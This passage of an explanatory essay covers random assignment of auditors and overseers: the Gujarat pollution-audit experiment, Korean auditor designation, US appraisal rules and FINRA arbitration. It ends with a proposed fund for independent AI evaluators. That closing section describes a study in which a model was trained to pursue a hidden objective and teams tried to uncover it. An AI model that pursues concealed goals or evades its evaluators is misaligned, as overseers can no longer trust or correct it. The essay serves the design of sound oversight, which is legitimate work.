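| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Dust readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that back-checks put just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still recorded far more dust readings just under the limit than the back-checks did.

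Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, 9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant assigned to it by lot than at a plant that had hired it. The improvement therefore can't be explained by the new system attracting more honest firms. When the researchers used back-checks to allow for differences in actual pollution, the difference within firms was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant.

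About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and most of it was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator closed plants, cut off their utilities or threatened closure after more than 70% of readings above ten times the limit, but after fewer than 10% of readings below one and a half times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to clean up, even if its auditor reported accurately. The 0.21 estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

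The same team tried a more familiar remedy, sending government inspectors to some plants about four times a year instead of twice. A preliminary analysis in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013) found that the extra inspections led to more citations for violations but no significant fall in pollution.

### Which changes mattered

The researchers introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one alone. They also expected the parts to depend on one another. Assignment removes the auditor's fear of losing the client, but without back-checks a plant could still secretly pay its auditor for a good report. Back-checks make detection more likely, but if plants still chose their auditors, that risk would have to outweigh the business that a lenient reputation brings in.

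The second year gives some evidence about the effect of accuracy pay. The pollution that assigned auditors reported fell over the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. Reported pollution at the other plants did not jump. But at about the same time, the auditors also learned how the researchers measured accuracy and what their own first-year scores were, and many plants got a different auditor in a new draw. Either change could have contributed to the jump.

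Back-checks may also have had a separate effect. After a recent check of one of their readings, audit firms became more accurate at plants that chose their own auditors, where the firms had not expected any checks. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative. They estimate that the whole package cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, but these figures depend on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution.

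### What Gujarat kept

The regulator's leadership approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012, but the High Court also had to agree, and the new system started only in 2015. Software now picks each auditor at random, so neither officials nor auditors can influence the match. According to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network that ran the experiment, plants pay a fixed cost for the audit. They can't negotiate it, but they are again paying for their own oversight.

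Gujarat did not adopt the back-checks in practice. 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that officials were still reviewing audit reports at their desks four years after the reform. Nobody gave a reason, though 3ie suggests a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. The back-checks matter because assignment alone doesn't stop a plant from paying its auditor on the side.

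India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), the national audit office, later examined audit reports on 26 large plants from 2017 to 2019. It found, in *Other important issues* (2022), that the reports' data on chimney emissions did not match the regulator's inspections or, where plants had them, automatic monitors. Only six reports calculated a plant's total emissions, and five of those were wrong. The public could not see any of the reports. The office concluded that the scheme's purpose was "defeated". Its sample was small and included power stations and refineries, unlike the small and medium-sized plants in the experiment, and a mismatch alone doesn't show that auditors were lenient. But the review contains no evidence that the accuracy achieved in the experiment lasted.

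Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the Gujarat system but made no changes. In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment of environmental auditors. The rules leave fees to later guidelines, and the duties they set for the agency supervising auditors do not include back-checks. They also list audits assigned by the company itself among an auditor's functions. If companies can use such an audit to meet a legal requirement, they could avoid random assignment.

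### State-designated auditors in South Korea

South Korea has several times changed who picks companies' auditors. Until 1984 the accountants' professional body assigned them, and critics blamed poor audits on a lack of incentive to improve. Companies were then free to choose their own, and critics blamed competition for clients instead. From 1991 the regulator designated auditors for certain companies, such as those with heavy debts or a suspicious change of auditor. It ranked audit firms mainly by size and companies by assets, then paired them in order rather than by lot.

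Bae, Kallapur and Rho (2013), in *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?*, studied these designations between 1993 and 2008 and found no consistent improvement. Designated companies had larger *discretionary accruals*, the portion of reported profit that depends on managers' judgment, and their auditors worked fewer hours. Discretionary accruals tend to be large when managers manipulate the accounts. Kim and Yi had reported the opposite in 2009, after comparing designated companies with companies that had never had a designated auditor. Bae and colleagues reproduced that result, but it changed when they also compared designated companies with themselves in other years.

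The old Korean rule was a weak test of independence because an auditor could still hope for future fees from the company. Designation usually lasted only a year or two, after which the company could rehire the auditor, and about half did. Bae and colleagues got similar results for designations that lasted more than three years, when the regulator had to replace the auditor anyway. But the regulator had picked companies it considered risky, and that selection is hard to adjust for fully.

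A 2017 law, passed after a huge accounting fraud at the shipbuilder Daewoo, introduced a broader rule. A listed company that has chosen its own auditor for six years must now accept the regulator's choice for the next three. The first auditors chosen under this rule started in 2020. By 2021, 50.5% of listed companies had an auditor chosen by the regulator under the new rule or the older one, according to Asia Economy's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit*.

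The company still pays the designated auditor, and it has little bargaining power because it can't choose another auditor. A Korean Accounting Association study for the regulator, described in Asia Economy's *Dimmed Accounting Reform*, found that fees rose by 45% in the first year under the new rule, while audit hours rose by 19%. These companies had paid less than others before the increase, so part of it may have been overdue, but after it they paid more than others, both in total and per hour. Gujarat had avoided this problem by fixing the fee.

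The same study found no clear improvement in audit quality. Discretionary accruals fell, but mainly in 2019, the year before the designated auditors arrived. Business groups concluded that changing auditors was enough and that the state need not choose the new one. But the outgoing auditors may have been more careful because they knew that someone their client had not picked would soon read the accounts. This would have worked like a back-check, and the effect would be weaker if the company could choose a sympathetic successor. The Korean data can't distinguish between these explanations.

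Later research is also divided. *Audit Quality under Periodic Auditor Designation, Voluntary Auditor Appointments* (2025) found that quality improved under designation and fell when it ended. But designated auditors did no better than freely chosen ones with the same tenure, except where they did more work. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having a new auditor. Kim and Kim's *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?* linked designation to better reporting, though the effect depended on the type of auditor. Mun's *Impact of Periodic Auditor Designation on Audit Quality* found no significant effect in 980 observations from 2019 and 2020. All of these researchers inferred quality from the published accounts. Nobody re-audited a random sample, so Korea has no equivalent of Gujarat's back-checks to show which auditors were right.

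Companies also complain that designated auditors are a poor fit. Asia Economy's *FSS Notifies Designated Auditors to 1,469 Companies... 55% Decrease in Re-designation Requests* reports a regulator's survey of 156 newly designated companies, in which respondents objected to high fees, unreasonable requests for documents and disputes between old and new auditors. Investment banks, pension funds and rating agencies told the regulator they viewed the rule favourably. A company would complain about an auditor who was too strict as well as one who was incompetent, so the survey can't show how much of the trouble came from poor matching.

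The regulator has since let companies with excellent audit governance postpone designation for three years. Asia Economy's *KT&G, KB Financial Group, and Hyundai Motor Securities Granted Three-Year Deferral* names three that received this deferral in September 2025. According to Asia Economy's *Mid-Sized Accounting Firms with High Audit Quality to Be Allowed to Audit*, a draft rule from July 2026 would also allow mid-sized audit firms with top quality scores to be designated to large listed companies, work previously reserved for the biggest firms. This would give assigned auditors a reason to improve, which critics had found missing before 1984.

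### Separating lenders' sales staff from appraisers

A 2009 American rule changed less. Before a bank lends money for a house, an appraiser estimates what the house is worth. Mortgage brokers and loan officers often chose the appraiser. Many of these brokers and officers earned a commission only if the loan went through, and a low valuation could prevent that. Between 2000 and 2007, about 11,000 appraisers signed a petition complaining that lenders pressed them for high valuations.

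New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that buy most American mortgages. From May 2009, the resulting Home Valuation Code of Conduct barred them from buying a loan if a broker or the lender's sales staff had chosen the appraiser. The lender could still choose the appraiser through another department or an appraisal management company. The code did not require lenders to choose appraisers by lot or pay them from a common pool. Congress replaced it with similar rules in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

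Lei Ding and Leonard Nakamura of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia studied the code using both approved and rejected mortgage applications. They found fewer inflated valuations, but also significantly more valuations below the agreed price, which made it harder for people to buy homes. Some of those low valuations may have been accurate, especially when house prices had been falling. The result suggests that a principal can reduce leniency just by taking the choice of overseer away from the people who profit most from it, though it doesn't show that the new valuations were more accurate overall.

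The code also gave more influence to appraisal management companies. Appraisers complained that these companies kept a large part of the fee and sent whoever was cheapest, sometimes from outside the area. The companies were not always independent, either. The investigation that led to the code began with one of them, eAppraiseIT, which Cuomo sued in 2007 for letting Washington Mutual influence which appraisers it used.

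### How parties get around a lot

A random draw loses much of its value if the parties can reject names afterwards. Most American investors in a dispute with their stockbroker must use arbitration run by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. In a typical case with one arbitrator, a computer draws ten names. Each side can strike four and ranks the rest, and FINRA appoints the available person with the best combined ranking.

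*Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (2018), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, examined two decades of arbitration cases between brokerage firms and their customers. The data included both the names drawn and the arbitrator chosen. Although the draw was random, arbitrators who tended to favour the industry were about 40% more likely to be selected than those who tended to favour consumers. Brokerage firms appear repeatedly and learn how arbitrators decide, while most customers have only one case.

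Suppose arbitrators' leniency towards firms follows a normal distribution, and only the firm knows how lenient each arbitrator is. The firm strikes the four toughest of the ten, the customer strikes four at random, and one of the rest is chosen at random. On average, the chosen arbitrator is 0.60 standard deviations more lenient than the pool, slightly more than if the firm had picked the more lenient of two arbitrators drawn at random. If both sides know the arbitrators equally well, their strikes cancel out.

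Strikes can also change how arbitrators in the pool behave. FINRA's arbitrators are paid only when selected, so those who want work have a reason to avoid looking hostile to the side that knows their records. Egan and colleagues estimated that choosing arbitrators without input from either side would raise the average award to consumers by about $60,000, and attributed about 40% of that gain to removing the arbitrators' incentive to favour the industry. Even a well-informed customer can't avoid this part of the bias, because it affects every arbitrator on the list.

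Litigants in some federal courts can get around random assignment by choosing where to file. Most courts draw a judge at random, but some draw only from the judges at the courthouse where the case is filed, so filing at a courthouse with one judge guarantees that judge. Waco, Texas, had a single federal judge, Alan Albright, who encouraged patent owners to file there, and nearly a quarter of new American patent cases went to his court in 2021. In July 2022 the district's chief judge ordered that new Waco patent cases be assigned at random among twelve judges.

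In Amarillo, Texas, nearly all federal civil cases went to Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk. Opponents of abortion sued there to challenge the federal approval of the drug mifepristone, and he suspended the approval in April 2023. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out the case the next year because the challengers lacked standing to sue. In March 2024 the federal courts' policy body, the Judicial Conference, recommended drawing judges at random from the whole district in cases that could block state or federal policies. The recommendation was not binding, and the district that includes Amarillo declined to follow it.

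### Expertise, fees and control of the list

Random assignment can also pick an overseer who doesn't understand the work. If only three of twelve auditors know an industry, a draw from all twelve picks someone else 75% of the time. Drawing only from those three solves this, but it makes the result easier to predict and gives more power to whoever decides which auditors qualify. For complex work, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year, because each needs time to learn the client's business.

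Fees are difficult to set. A company can't bargain effectively when it must accept one auditor, as happened in Korea. A flat fee prevents overcharging but pays too little for unusually hard cases, and an auditor who can't earn more by working longer may do less than the case needs. The fund could pay more for larger or more complicated work, but then someone must judge how complicated each case is.

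Parties also have a reason to influence whoever runs the list or fund. In 2022 a Georgia judge threw out an arbitration award after finding that a lawyer for Wells Fargo had an understanding with FINRA that kept certain arbitrators off the lists in the lawyer's cases. An appeals court later reversed the decision, and a law firm hired by FINRA found no such agreement. Even so, the dispute shows why parties need to be able to check how an organiser produces a list. Gujarat's software removes discretion from the draw, but officials still decide who can be an auditor.

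### A common pool for AI evaluators

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes an AI Assessment Fund that would select and pay the outside evaluators who test AI models, so that developers don't. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million by the paper's estimate. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with input from the industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications, rotate evaluators who work with a single company, and give them a protected way to report interference. The proposal does not require the fund to choose evaluators by lot, and no trial like the one in Gujarat has tested it.

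Such a fund would remove the direct commercial tie created when a developer hires its own evaluator, as the companies in the White House accord have agreed to do. But evaluators would still depend on developers for access, unless the developers agreed in advance to give fixed terms of access to whoever the fund sends.

Developers would probably ask for a veto, and some would have good reasons, since an evaluator might have weak security or close ties to a competitor. But vetoes do more harm when few evaluators are qualified. Suppose evaluators' leniency is normally distributed and a developer can predict it perfectly. If the developer can strike two names from a pool of twenty before a random draw, it gains 0.18 standard deviations of leniency on average. If it can strike two from a pool of five, it gains 0.55, nearly half of the 1.16 it would gain by choosing freely from those five. The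 fund could limit the harm by requiring a reason for each veto and having someone other than the developer judge that reason.

A small pool also makes it hard to assign specialised evaluations by lot. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes different skills from testing whether it deceives its users, and some evaluators can do only one of these. If only two organisations can do a particular test and one has a conflict of interest, the fund has to choose the other. As a compromise, the fund could assign some evaluations by lot and let developers choose evaluators for the rest, much as reserving half of the assignments limited a collector's influence over raters. The fund could also pay to train new evaluators, which would give later draws more candidates.

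The overseen companies could also gain influence over the fund itself. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, could recruit the founding members and provide the initial money. That could get the fund started quickly, but the companies would help build the body that chooses their overseers. If contributions are voluntary, a company that supplies $50 million of a $150 million fund can threaten to leave when it dislikes the results. A compulsory levy, like the one on listed companies that pays for the PCAOB, would weaken that threat, but it would need a law.

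The fund would also need a way to measure evaluators' accuracy. A second evaluator could repeat a random sample of tests on the same version of a model, if the developer kept that version available. The fund could also plant a known flaw in a model and see which evaluators find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the objective was. Three teams found it, all of them with access to the model's internal workings and training data. A fund could run similar tests and pay evaluators partly by their results, as the Gujarat researchers did with auditors. These tests would measure only the ability to find the kinds of flaw that the organisers know how to plant.
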